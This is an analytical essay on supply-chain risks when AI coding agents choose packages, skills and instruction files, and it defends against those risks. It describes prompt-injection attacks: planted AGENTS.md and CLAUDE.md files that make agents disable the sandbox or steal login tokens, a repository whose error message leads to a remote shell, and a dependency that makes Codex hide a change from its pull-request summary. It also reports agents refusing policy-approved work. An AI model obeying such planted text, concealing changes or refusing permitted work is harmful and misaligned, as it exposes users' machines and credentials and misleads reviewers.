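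## What changes when an agent chooses the packages?

Adding a package to a project involves three decisions: which package to use, which version to install, and whether its install scripts may run. Developers used to make all three, though often without much thought. A coding agent can make them during a task, and the user may find out only by reading the finished change.

### Packages that don't exist

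A hallucinated package is usually harmless, because the registry has nothing under that name and the install fails. But an attacker can ask a popular model programming questions, note the package names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. After that, the install succeeds for anyone whose model suggests that name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. The study collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. It then checked the packages each model named against full lists of those on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, counting repeats, 19.7% didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and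 21.7% for open ones.

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker if the model will invent it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names every time and never repeated 39%. A researcher had earlier published a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and made other software depend on it.

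In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model named did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek, an open-weight model, was no longer much worse than the rest. Churilov's earlier figures, up to 6.1%, were too high, partly because they counted as errors correct code that imported a real package by a module name different from the package's name.

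All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov found, or 1.1%. One of the 25 carried malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. If people picked names at random, about one package mention in 2,000 would be an invented name that someone registers within six months. That is a low risk for a single install, though attackers would presumably raise it by choosing the names that models invent most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had already held malware, which the registries had since removed.

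### Can agents check before they install?

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can search the registry first, or read the error when an install fails and try another name. There is little evidence yet on how well this works. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave seven models a project that used the Python package Celery without naming it in the documentation, and every model worked out the right name in every run. But Celery is well known, so this was an easy test. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covered 32 combinations of model and programming language, and giving models retrieved information reduced invented names in only 18 of them, according to *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026).

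Checking that a package name exists doesn't protect an agent once an attacker has registered that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small, locally run models were already on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. An agent therefore also needs to consider a package's age, downloads and publisher.

People don't always check either, especially when a tool makes the suggestion. Koi found AI code editors recommending extensions that were missing from Open VSX, then registered six of the names before an attacker could and uploaded empty placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them, although they had no icon and their descriptions identified them as placeholders. Koi told the editors' makers in November 2025, and Cursor fixed the problem within about a week. Google closed the report twice before accepting it, and marked it fixed on January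 1, 2026. Windsurf hadn't replied when Koi published its findings.

Agents can be just as trusting with skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that searched ClawHub installed the top result, and the researchers never saw one leave the choice to the user.

### Real packages from the wrong place

Bagmar and Saraf's main experiment concerned names and sources that a project's own files supplied. They asked agents to set up projects whose files contained a trap, and counted a success only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. They used nine combinations of a model and an agent program, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. These are the totals for all nine:

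| Trap in the project | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a popular package's name | 268 of 270 runs |
| Plausible misspelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Error message that suggests the wrong package | 90 of 90 |
| Package from an untrusted registry on the web | 30 of 90 |
| Package from an untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

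Misspelled package names have long fooled people, but the agents spotted most of them. They were much worse at noticing when a package came from the wrong registry. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled names, while companies routinely use their own registries for good reasons.

The results depended on the program around the model as well as the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI when the registry was on the web, catching it in all ten runs there and in none of the ten in Claude Code. A team therefore can't assume that a model that behaved safely in one agent will do so in another.

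### Which version does the agent pick?

Models learn about packages from training data with a cutoff date, so the versions they learn are often old. Sharma and colleagues gave agents 60 tasks that needed a package but didn't mention one. In runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%.

Neither model did this on npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that look up the newest version. For GitHub Actions, which have no such command, both models wrote a version from memory, and it was outdated in every run. For Java packages, Opus usually checked the registry first and chose an outdated version in six of 30 runs, while DeepSeek checked less often and chose one in 19. Whether the model looked up the version seems to explain most of the difference. The agents sometimes chose an old version on purpose,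 to stay compatible with other software.

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) checked 117,062 dependency changes for vulnerabilities. The changes came from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available in 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable one.

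| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 924 | 659 |
| Bad choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |

A major upgrade can break existing code, so the agents' mistakes were also harder to undo. But Singla and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents and people were doing similar work, and the work probably differed. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, while the agents' averaged fewer than two, which suggests that people were doing more bulk updates. People may have fixed more vulnerabilities because that was the purpose of their changes.

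*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, and it judged their versioning practices to be strong when they added one. Agents mostly used libraries without adding new ones, so the fear that they fill projects with unnecessary packages isn't well supported, at least in popular repositories.

### Is only one version in five safe?

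*State of Dependency Management 2025*, from the security company Endor Labs (Plate and Compagna, 2025), reports a much more alarming figure: only one in five dependency versions that AI coding assistants recommended was safe to use. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* defines a safe version as one that exists and has no known vulnerabilities.

This definition combines invented package names with nonexistent versions of real packages, which are different problems. If a version doesn't exist, the install fails, which wastes time but can't infect anyone, because only the package's maintainers can publish new versions. An invented package name is more dangerous because any stranger can register it.

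The headline figures are also the highest in each range. Plate and Compagna give 49% for vulnerable versions and 34% for nonexistent ones, but the vulnerable share ranged from 44% to 49% depending on the model. According to Resilient Cyber (2025), which describes the test, the nonexistent share ranged from 15.5% to 33.7% across three models in Cursor.

Even 44% is about 18 times the rate Singla and colleagues found for agents. Endor Labs tested models' recommendations, while Singla and colleagues examined agents' pull requests to real projects, where a package manager often picks the version and a failed install forces a correction. The pull request figure is probably the better guide to what ends up in popular projects. The Endor Labs figure shows what can happen when a developer copies a model's suggestion without checking it.

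Newer models recommend nonexistent package versions less often. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* covers about 37,000 upgrade recommendations from each of several models, all working without live registry data. Earlier models such as GPT-5 invented about one in four of the versions they recommended, while the best newer model invented about one in 16. The original sample dates from June to August 2025, according to Digital Today.

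The newer models also advised making no change about a third of the time, up from 17%. This advice was usually reasonable, since by Sonatype's own figures at least 93% of the "no change" recommendations were for packages with no known vulnerability. Sonatype still counts it as a risk because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious vulnerabilities in place. Sonatype sells the live data it recommends as the remedy, but its finding that a small model with such data did better than the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 fits what Sharma and colleagues observed with registry lookups.

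### The newest version can be the wrong one

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a hook that checks each dependency against the registry before the agent can save it. If the version is old or the package doesn't exist, the hook blocks the change and reports what to fix. In runs with an outdated version, the agents then moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek.

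DeepSeek sometimes mistook the hook's message for a prompt injection because the message mentioned versions newer than the model's training data. In one run, it concluded that a real release didn't exist. Opus never described the message as an injection. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as if they came from the user.

Always requiring the latest release conflicts with a waiting period. During the three hours of the Axios attack, YUL would presumably have rejected an exact pin on the previous, safe version and directed the agent to install the malicious one. Sharma and colleagues count the delay to fixes as a drawback of waiting periods. A better rule would require the newest version that has passed the waiting period and has no known vulnerability, with an exception for urgent fixes. The same hook could enforce this rule.

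### When an agent approves its own install scripts

An agent has to edit package.json for ordinary work, so a team can't protect npm 12's script approvals by simply locking the file.

Suppose an agent adds an image-processing package that uses an install script to compile some code. npm skips the script, and the program fails because a file is missing. The agent reads the error, finds npm's warning about the skipped script, and runs `npm approve-scripts`. Each step is a sensible way to finish the task, but only the agent has decided that the script is safe.

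The allowlist is still useful here. The malicious package in the Axios attack had a script that Axios didn't need, so skipping it would have broken nothing, and an agent would have had no reason to approve it. The danger is greater if the agent uses the `--all` option to approve every waiting script at once. An approval also adds a line to package.json that a reviewer can question before merging, although the script may already have run on the developer's computer.

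To get the full value of the list, a team has to keep the agent from approving packages itself. A hook like YUL, which inspects changes to package.json before the agent saves them, could send any change to the approvals to a person. Sharma and colleagues mention skipping install scripts as future work. Such a hook would also have to cover shell commands that can edit the file. Bagmar and Saraf built a similar hook for Python that reads `pip install` commands, but they acknowledge that it misses other ways of installing packages.

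### Limiting the cost of a bad choice

Some proposed rules for agents work even when the agent fails to recognize malware:

- **Install only from the lockfile.** For existing dependencies, the agent uses `npm ci` and never regenerates the lockfile just to make an error go away.
- **Show new dependencies for review.** If a task needs another package, the agent proposes the lockfile change and waits for a person to accept it before installing.
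- **Separate installation from execution.** One environment can reach the registry and downloads the packages with scripts off. The project's code and tests then run in another environment without network access.
- **Keep credentials out.** The agent gets only the keys that the task needs, and they expire soon afterwards.

The review rule depends on people reading the change, and few people read changes to lockfiles. An agent could help by writing a short summary of each new package's name, age, publisher, number of dependencies and any install scripts. The reviewer would need to get those facts from the registry through a separate program, because an agent that has been fooled could write a misleading summary.

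Separating the two environments also helps against malware that runs on import. The malware could still run, but it couldn't send out stolen data because it would have no network connection. It could still alter the project's files, so someone would have to review the agent's changes. Removing credentials protects against both kinds of attack and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but it is harder in practice because an agent started from a developer's terminal normally inherits whatever keys are there.

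### What agents can do that people rarely do

An agent can download a package, read its code and check its release date before every install. Few developers would do that for one package, let alone for the 80 that a single install may bring in.

Some agents already do this without being told to. When Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry in Claude Code, it had downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings. It then refused to install the package. Most of the other combinations installed it, and Sonnet 4.6 reported in one run that the setup was complete.

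Sonnet installed the malicious package in ten runs, and in all ten it identified the package as malicious when the user then asked for a quick security review. By then the code had already run, so the review would have had to come first to prevent any harm.

Telling agents to be careful helped only with the risk named in the instruction. Asking Codex to check where packages came from raised its detection of a hidden registry from 0% to 93%, but it still installed versions with known vulnerabilities. In a separate test, Sonnet refused a vulnerable version in two of ten runs without special instructions and in all ten when told to check versions. The models could identify the vulnerabilities but often didn't check for them during setup unless told to.

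Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people on the same projects, so they can't say whether agents do better or worse than a typical developer. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that the human standard isn't high.

A program can apply a policy every time without relying on the model to apply it. Bagmar and Saraf's hook checks each package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities before pip runs. It caught 10 of the 11 traps they tested, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had missed. The only trap it missed was a wrong package suggested by an error message, which every agent had caught. Its name and source checks wrongly blocked only five of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. Bagmar and Saraf designed the hook with these traps in mind, so it may do worse against an attacker who knows how it works.

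## Where does the comparison with package managers fail?

*We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) contains the strongest version of the comparison. Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at Figma and Webflow respectively, argue that npm had already shown the danger of trusting packages that anyone can publish, and that agent tools launched with open publishing anyway.

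Their best evidence is a test in which OX Security submitted a malicious sample entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. In another test, in June 2026, a security firm got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, which reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The skill fetched its real content from an outside link, which the scanners never checked again.

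The main skill marketplaces were scanning skills by March 2026, so Badlani and Bansal go too far when they write that agents have none of the registries' protections. But they are right about how strangers' work gets published and found. The comparison with package managers is weaker once that work reaches the user's computer, because an agent acts on text as well as code.

### Text has no install step

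npm could block install scripts because there is a definite moment when it starts them. Instructions have no such moment. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that a skill affects an agent's behavior as soon as its text enters the context, the material the model is working from.

In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. Nobody knew how the file got there.

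Web pages can save a file to a user's Downloads folder without a click and choose its name and contents, so a website could put an AGENTS.md file there. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file by default and only showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't do this for plain text.

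The planted file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it contained instructions for Codex to add a tool server to its settings. The server's command installed function-color through a macOS program for launching jobs, outside Codex's control. The file also contained instructions to start a second Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. Because the settings apply to the whole computer, later sessions in any project would run the attacker's command too.

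*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the program in more than 90% of Forever's attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone helped the attack succeed, since a short request to install the package gets refused.

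For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that asked Claude to save a small settings change, supposedly for a company's internal gateway. The change would send Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Each request carries the user's login token, so an attacker running that server could take over the account. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but Claude went along with this one about half the time.

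*AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, notes that nobody outside the company has checked these figures. The two rates also come from different attacks, so they can't show how much safer one product is than the other. The Codex attack works only if the user has already used Codex in Downloads, because Codex follows AGENTS.md files only in trusted folders. Forever says about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads.

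Forever concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. That seems too pessimistic. Codex could refuse to trust the Downloads folder, or ask again whenever a new instruction file appears, as it already does for hooks. Either change would close this route, but wouldn't help with text that an agent has to read to do its job, such as setup notes and error messages.

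### An ordinary-looking repository

In June 2026 researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI systems, used setup notes and an error message to take over a developer's computer. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running:

1. Claude Code read the setup notes and installed the listed packages.
2. It tried to use the project's own Python package, which stopped with an error message naming a command to run first.
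3. It ran that command to fix the error.
4. The command started a script that looked up a record in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. DNS records can also hold free text, and the script ran the text as a command.
5. That command connected the computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker type commands as the developer.

The developer's screen showed only that the platform was initializing and the environment was ready. The attacker could change the DNS record at any time without touching the repository. Oricil raised the same weakness in npm's approvals, where a reviewed script can later download something new.

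The setup script contained a line that ran whatever text came back from the network. A careful reader or a simple rule could flag that line, although Hall and Engelbrecht claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. A person who followed the same notes would also have been compromised. But the agent removes what Bagmar and Saraf call an incidental review, the moment before pressing Enter when a developer may notice something odd.

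Agents don't obey every message they read, and in Bagmar and Saraf's tests they always spotted an error message that recommended a wrong package. The 0DIN message recommended the project's own command, so Claude Code had little reason to suspect it. Bagmar and Saraf also cite experiments by Qu and colleagues, in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defenses, but the same attack succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when hidden in documentation that the agent reused.

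The problem persists in later models. The AI Now Institute built an exploit that works against Claude Code and Codex when people use them to look for vulnerabilities. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

Instructions planted by a malicious package can make a coding agent mislead the person reviewing its work. NVIDIA's AI Red Team built a malicious dependency that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected that it was running inside Codex. According to a summary on daily.dev, the file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to Go programs and to leave the change out of its pull request summaries. OpenAI concluded that this was not much riskier than any compromised dependency. That is true of access, since a malicious package can already run commands, but an ordinary malicious package can't easily make the agent's summary mislead the reviewer.

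### What hashes and signatures miss

A lockfile can protect a skill from tampering just as it protects a package. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) studies a tool that already writes lockfiles for skills and agent settings.

Hashes have also stopped an attack in a plugin marketplace. Forte Group's *When Nothing in the Repository Appears Malicious* describes a researcher who took over an abandoned GitHub name that Anthropic's community plugin marketplace still pointed to. The installer rejected the researcher's copy of the plugin because the marketplace had recorded the hash of the original commit, but the installer's "Open Homepage" link still led to the researcher's repository without a warning.

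But a hash can't determine what a model will do with the text. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on otherwise normal skills that contained hidden harmful instructions. Some were instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of these, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3%.

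These models are about a year old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The differences between models are still a problem for anyone reviewing a skill. A team might test a skill with one model, lock its hash and later switch models. The lockfile would not change, but the skill could behave quite differently.

Schmotz and colleagues found that whether an attack worked depended more on where the harmful line was in the file than on the user's request. An attacker could therefore try several positions before publishing.

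Ordinary code also behaves differently on different computers, but a programmer can usually work out why from the code and its documentation. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that skills have no formal description of what they need, what they change or what should be true afterwards. It cites a finding that using a skill with the wrong model cut task performance by 15%.

*Agent Skill Security* (2026) argues that tools like Sigstore can verify a skill's files but can't assess how a model will interpret them. Signatures don't prove that packages are safe either, as the TanStack attack showed, but it may be more tempting to treat a skill's signature as proof because many agents fully trust signed and approved skills. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares this to assuming that a signed program contains no malware.

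A rule that agents follow only signed instruction files would have stopped the file in the Downloads folder, but not one that an attacker signed with a stolen account or one that its real author wrote to do harm.

### When the same sentence is safe or harmful

In one of their tests, Schmotz and colleagues took a skill that helps an agent make presentations and added a line telling the agent to back up each changed file to a central server. The agent should do this if the company has approved that server, but if it hasn't, following the same line sends company documents to a stranger.

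Schmotz and colleagues wrote 41 instructions of this kind. Without a policy, agents followed them between 41% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. On average, three models followed 47% of the instructions with no policy, 43% when a policy approved the action and 26% when a policy warned against it. The warning helped, but the agents still sometimes broke the rule, and they often refused work that the company had explicitly allowed.

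Using a model to screen the skills in advance had a similar problem. The screening models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and spotted most of the altered ones. But most of the models kept rejecting the altered skills after the researchers supplied a policy that made the added line legitimate.

A marketplace scanner knows even less, because it sees neither the company's policy nor the user's task. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built a scanner that caught 93% of the test skills that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed files. A command that deletes a user's project folder looks just like one in an honest cleanup script. (The samples were small, but a larger one wouldn't change the reason.)

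Code that is harmless in an ordinary program can also be dangerous inside an agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 17,022 skills and found 520 that exposed passwords or keys. Most of the accidental leaks came from debugging output. When programmers print an access key while testing an ordinary program, the key usually appears only on their screen. An agent captures the same output and adds it to the model's context, where anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to get it. In 76.3% of cases, the researchers had to read both the skill's instructions and its code to find the leak.

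### Where agents have the advantage

npm kept its old default for years partly because a change would have broken existing projects. Agents have less history to protect. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). SkillsMP already listed 1.64 million of them by June 2026, so this advantage is shrinking, but few skills have years of other software built on top of them.

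A few companies also control the most widely used coding agents and can change their defaults in months. Anthropic made auto mode the default within five months of its first release, while npm took ten years to turn off install scripts.

Fast changes can create risks as well as remove them. KIberblick explains that since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md. An attacker who plants one AGENTS.md file may now reach users of both Claude Code and Codex. The companies behind these agents also have little control over the marketplaces and MCP servers that other people run.

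Agent makers can also build confinement into the product, as OpenAI did with the sandbox in *Codex*. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, security researcher Rehberger approved of OpenAI keeping network access off by default in the cloud version. He warned that full internet access would let a hijacked agent send the user's code and secrets anywhere.

The security consultancy NCC Group studied Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and found that some agents leave the sandbox off by default and that sandboxes differ between operating systems.

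### Check the source or limit the agent?

These differences lead to two views about what to fix first. Badlani and Bansal start with the controls that package registries developed: signing, verification and an inventory of everything an agent loads. They also want narrower permissions, but as a lower priority. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) takes the same approach and proposes a version of Sigstore for skills. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) suggests a shared marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would screen every version of every skill by the same criteria.

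Schmotz and colleagues would treat every skill as untrusted, give it only the access it needs, and require authorization for actions that affect the outside world. One of them works at Snyk, which sells security scanning, yet they conclude that screening can't solve the problem. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an injected instruction that fools an agent but can't delete files because the agent has no access to the deletion command.

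Neither approach would have stopped all the attacks described so far:

| Attack | Checking sources | Limiting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder | Works if the agent refuses instruction files from unknown sources | Works if the agent can't change its settings or start an unrestricted session |
| 0DIN's repository | Little help if the developer accepts the author | Works if setup commands have no network access |
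| Tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor | Works if the editor compares hashes with the genuine extension | Little help unless the limits also cover extensions |
| NVIDIA's malicious dependency | Works if the check keeps the dependency out | Little help, since the agent needs to edit the project's code |

Source checks fail when a trusted author's account or build is compromised, and they have nothing to check when text has no identifiable author. They also cover only one item at a time. Suppose one skill reads customer records and another posts summaries to a public website. Each may be safe by itself, but an agent that uses both could leak data. *Scan Before You Install* acknowledges that its marketplace wouldn't catch this.

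Limits on access don't prevent harm that the agent's normal permissions allow. An agent that fixes bugs has to be able to change code, so it can also add bugs. Network limits have a similar gap, because many teams will need to let their agents reach GitHub, where the attackers behind Shai-Hulud and Miasma published stolen secrets.

The two approaches can work together. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* proposes that a person approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, while a verified skill would need approval only for actions outside a signed list of permitted actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) adds that a malicious insider would then have to declare the dangerous permissions in a signed document, which would make the attack easier to notice and investigate.

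### What evidence would decide between them?

The most useful experiment would run the same tasks and attacks with source checks alone, access limits alone, and both, and measure the harm done and the legitimate work completed. Schmotz and colleagues tested warnings and screening but not the restricted permissions they recommend, so their results are better evidence that the alternatives are weak than that their own proposal works.

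More than nine in ten of the Codex actions in OpenAI's sample did not need to leave the sandbox. This suggests that an agent can do most of its work under fairly tight restrictions, though other teams may need network access more often.

A record of where the harmful material in real attacks came from would also help. If most of it came from unknown publishers, as the hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills apparently did, checking sources would stop many attacks. If attackers mostly hijacked projects or companies that users trusted, as in the Miasma and Cursor cases, limits on what agents can do would matter more. Well-known incidents aren't a fair sample, because attacks on trusted names get more attention.

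Until someone collects this evidence, limits seem the better place to start, particularly for text. They can work whether an instruction comes from a signed skill, an error message or a file nobody remembers downloading, but only if they also cover MCP servers, hooks and approved installs.

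## Which protections came too late, and which can still come early for agents?

A protection came too late if three things happened before it became the default: someone publicly documented the risk, a workable fix existed, and attackers carried out large attacks that the fix would have stopped. Only the default counts because most developers never turned on the optional versions.

| Measure | Risk documented | Workable fix | Large attack before the default | Too late? |
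|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfiles, npm | By 2012 | 2012 | None known before the 2017 default | No |
| Two-factor login, npm | By 2017 | 2017 | eslint-scope, 2018 | Yes |
| Install scripts off, npm | 2016 | 2022 at the latest | Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Yes |
| Waiting periods | 2016 | 2019 | chalk and debug, 2025 | Yes, and npm's is still off |
| Provenance checks at installation | 2019 | Only for some packages | Axios, 2026 | Unclear |
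| Staged publishing, npm | 2016 | May 2026 | Shai-Hulud, Axios, TanStack | No, because npm hadn't built it |

Install scripts are the clearest case. Bun left them off from its first public release in 2022, and npm took four more years.

Provenance checks are harder to judge. Refusing releases that lack their usual provenance would have blocked one of the two malicious Axios versions. But in Santos-Grueiro's count, more than four in five compromised npm packages had no earlier evidence to compare against, so the check wasn't yet workable as a default.

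Staged publishing exposes a weakness in the test of whether a protection came too late, because a registry that never builds a protection is never counted as late. npm has now built staged publishing but left it optional, so the next large attack it would have stopped will count against that decision. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that GitHub applied only the moderate changes automatically, while staged and trusted publishing remain opt-in.

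Some fixes came weeks too late. TanStack's attackers poisoned a shared build cache in May 2026. GitHub stopped untrusted workflows from writing to it in June, Ose and Steindler report.

### Six attacks and five measures

The Axios attackers got in with a stolen token, the TanStack attackers through a hijacked build, and the Miasma attackers through a commit to a project's own files. Miasma also spread through npm packages, but the grid covers only the commits. Three other attacks from 2026 involved an editor extension, an MCP server and a lookalike package.

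On May 18, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with more than 2.2 million installs. VPNCentral's *Compromised Nx Console extension stole developer and cloud secrets* reports that the TanStack attack a week earlier had leaked an Nx developer's GitHub credentials through GitHub's command-line program. The security company Aikido reports that the malicious version was on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes and on Open VSX for about 36. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that in that time it infected a GitHub employee's computer, and that the attackers copied roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

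In September, the GHAPPIER attackers hijacked dforge-mcp, an MCP server published on npm. Mascellino writes that the attacker edited the release workflow to publish unattended, and that the malicious version was the latest release for just under 36 minutes. The malicious code ran when someone launched the server, so installing it did no harm by itself.

The malicious npm package indexed-btree imitated a legitimate library, sorted-btree. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) explains that the attackers hid the malware in the function that stores a value, so it ran only when a program used the library. The package first appeared on June 18 and had millions of downloads. The campaign may have earned its operators about 109 ether, or €231,000.

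The grid assumes that every user or maintainer had turned on each measure and that extensions had an equivalent of it. "Slowed" means that a measure would have protected some of the people it covered.

| Attack | Scripts off | Lockfile | One-day wait | Provenance check | Staged publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, March | Stopped | Slowed | Stopped | Slowed | Stopped |
| TanStack, May | Stopped | Slowed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
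| Nx Console, May | Missed | Slowed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
| Miasma's repository commits, June | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| indexed-btree, June | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| dforge-mcp, September | Missed | Slowed | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |

Lockfiles only slow these attacks, because they protect a project only until its next update. The marks for staged publishing depend on maintainers refusing releases they hadn't made, and the Axios mark also depends on its maintainers having turned off direct publishing. A refusal seems realistic for Nx Console, since the maintainer received an email about the upload six minutes after Microsoft registered it. Staged publishing can't help with indexed-btree because the attackers owned the package and would have approved their own release. The waiting-period mark for indexed-btree is less certain, because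 a wait might have protected some users if the attackers added the malware only shortly before npm removed the package.

Waiting periods and staged publishing each stop four of the six attacks. Waiting ranks first for a team that installs packages, because the team can adopt it without help from publishers. Blocking scripts ranks third and stops two attacks. Lockfiles stop none completely, but a team still needs one because any install without it can bring in new package versions. Provenance checks rank last. Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks also put waiting well ahead of the provenance rule.

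Kurmi, who writes for the security company StepSecurity, compared five incidents from the same two days in May with the company's products and found that no single product covered all five. StepSecurity has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells several products, but the comparison supports it. For example, none of the five package measures would have stopped the Miasma commits.

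### What happens when attackers know the defaults

The grid also assumes that attackers would have used the same methods under different defaults. In practice they use whatever works against current defaults, so a measure's record before it becomes a default overstates how well it will work afterwards.

Attackers may already be adapting to the blocking of install scripts. According to The Hacker News, the security company Checkmarx thinks attackers hid indexed-btree's malware in ordinary code because of npm 12. The timing is consistent with this, since the package appeared nine days after GitHub announced the new defaults. But the event-stream attacker also used ordinary code in 2018, when install scripts ran freely, so one campaign is weak evidence of a shift.

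Other attackers didn't change their methods. On July 11, three days after npm 12 came out, someone published a malicious version of jscrambler, a package for protecting JavaScript code, with a preinstall script that stole cloud credentials and the configuration files of AI coding tools. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes this as bypassing npm's new protections. That seems wrong, because npm 12 skips preinstall scripts unless the project has approved them. The attackers probably expected that most people hadn't upgraded yet.

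A better long-term ranking would consider how hard each measure is for an attacker to get around. An attacker can get around npm 12's script blocking by moving code from an install script to a module. To get around a waiting period, a hijacked package has to go unnoticed for days while its real owners and outside researchers are watching. In the TanStack case, an outsider reported the malware about 20 minutes after release, according to devtake. To get around staged publishing, an attacker has to fool or hack the person who approves the release. By this standard, staged publishing ranks above waiting periods, and script blocking ranks further below both than the grid suggests.

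Attackers who own a package can wait before using it in an attack. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (InfoQ, 2026) describes an attacker who bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, planted a backdoor and left it unused for eight months. If waiting periods become universal, more attackers will probably build or buy packages instead of hijacking them. That takes more time and money, but indexed-btree's download count suggests that it can work, though download counts are easy to inflate.

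Delays also help less when nobody monitors an account. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the owner time to object. In the debate that InfoQ summarizes, one commenter described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. That would have let the commenter reset the author's password and ship code to about 70,000 companies. If the author no longer reads that email, a delay of 72 hours or even 30 days won't lead to an objection.

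### Where the protections for agents stand

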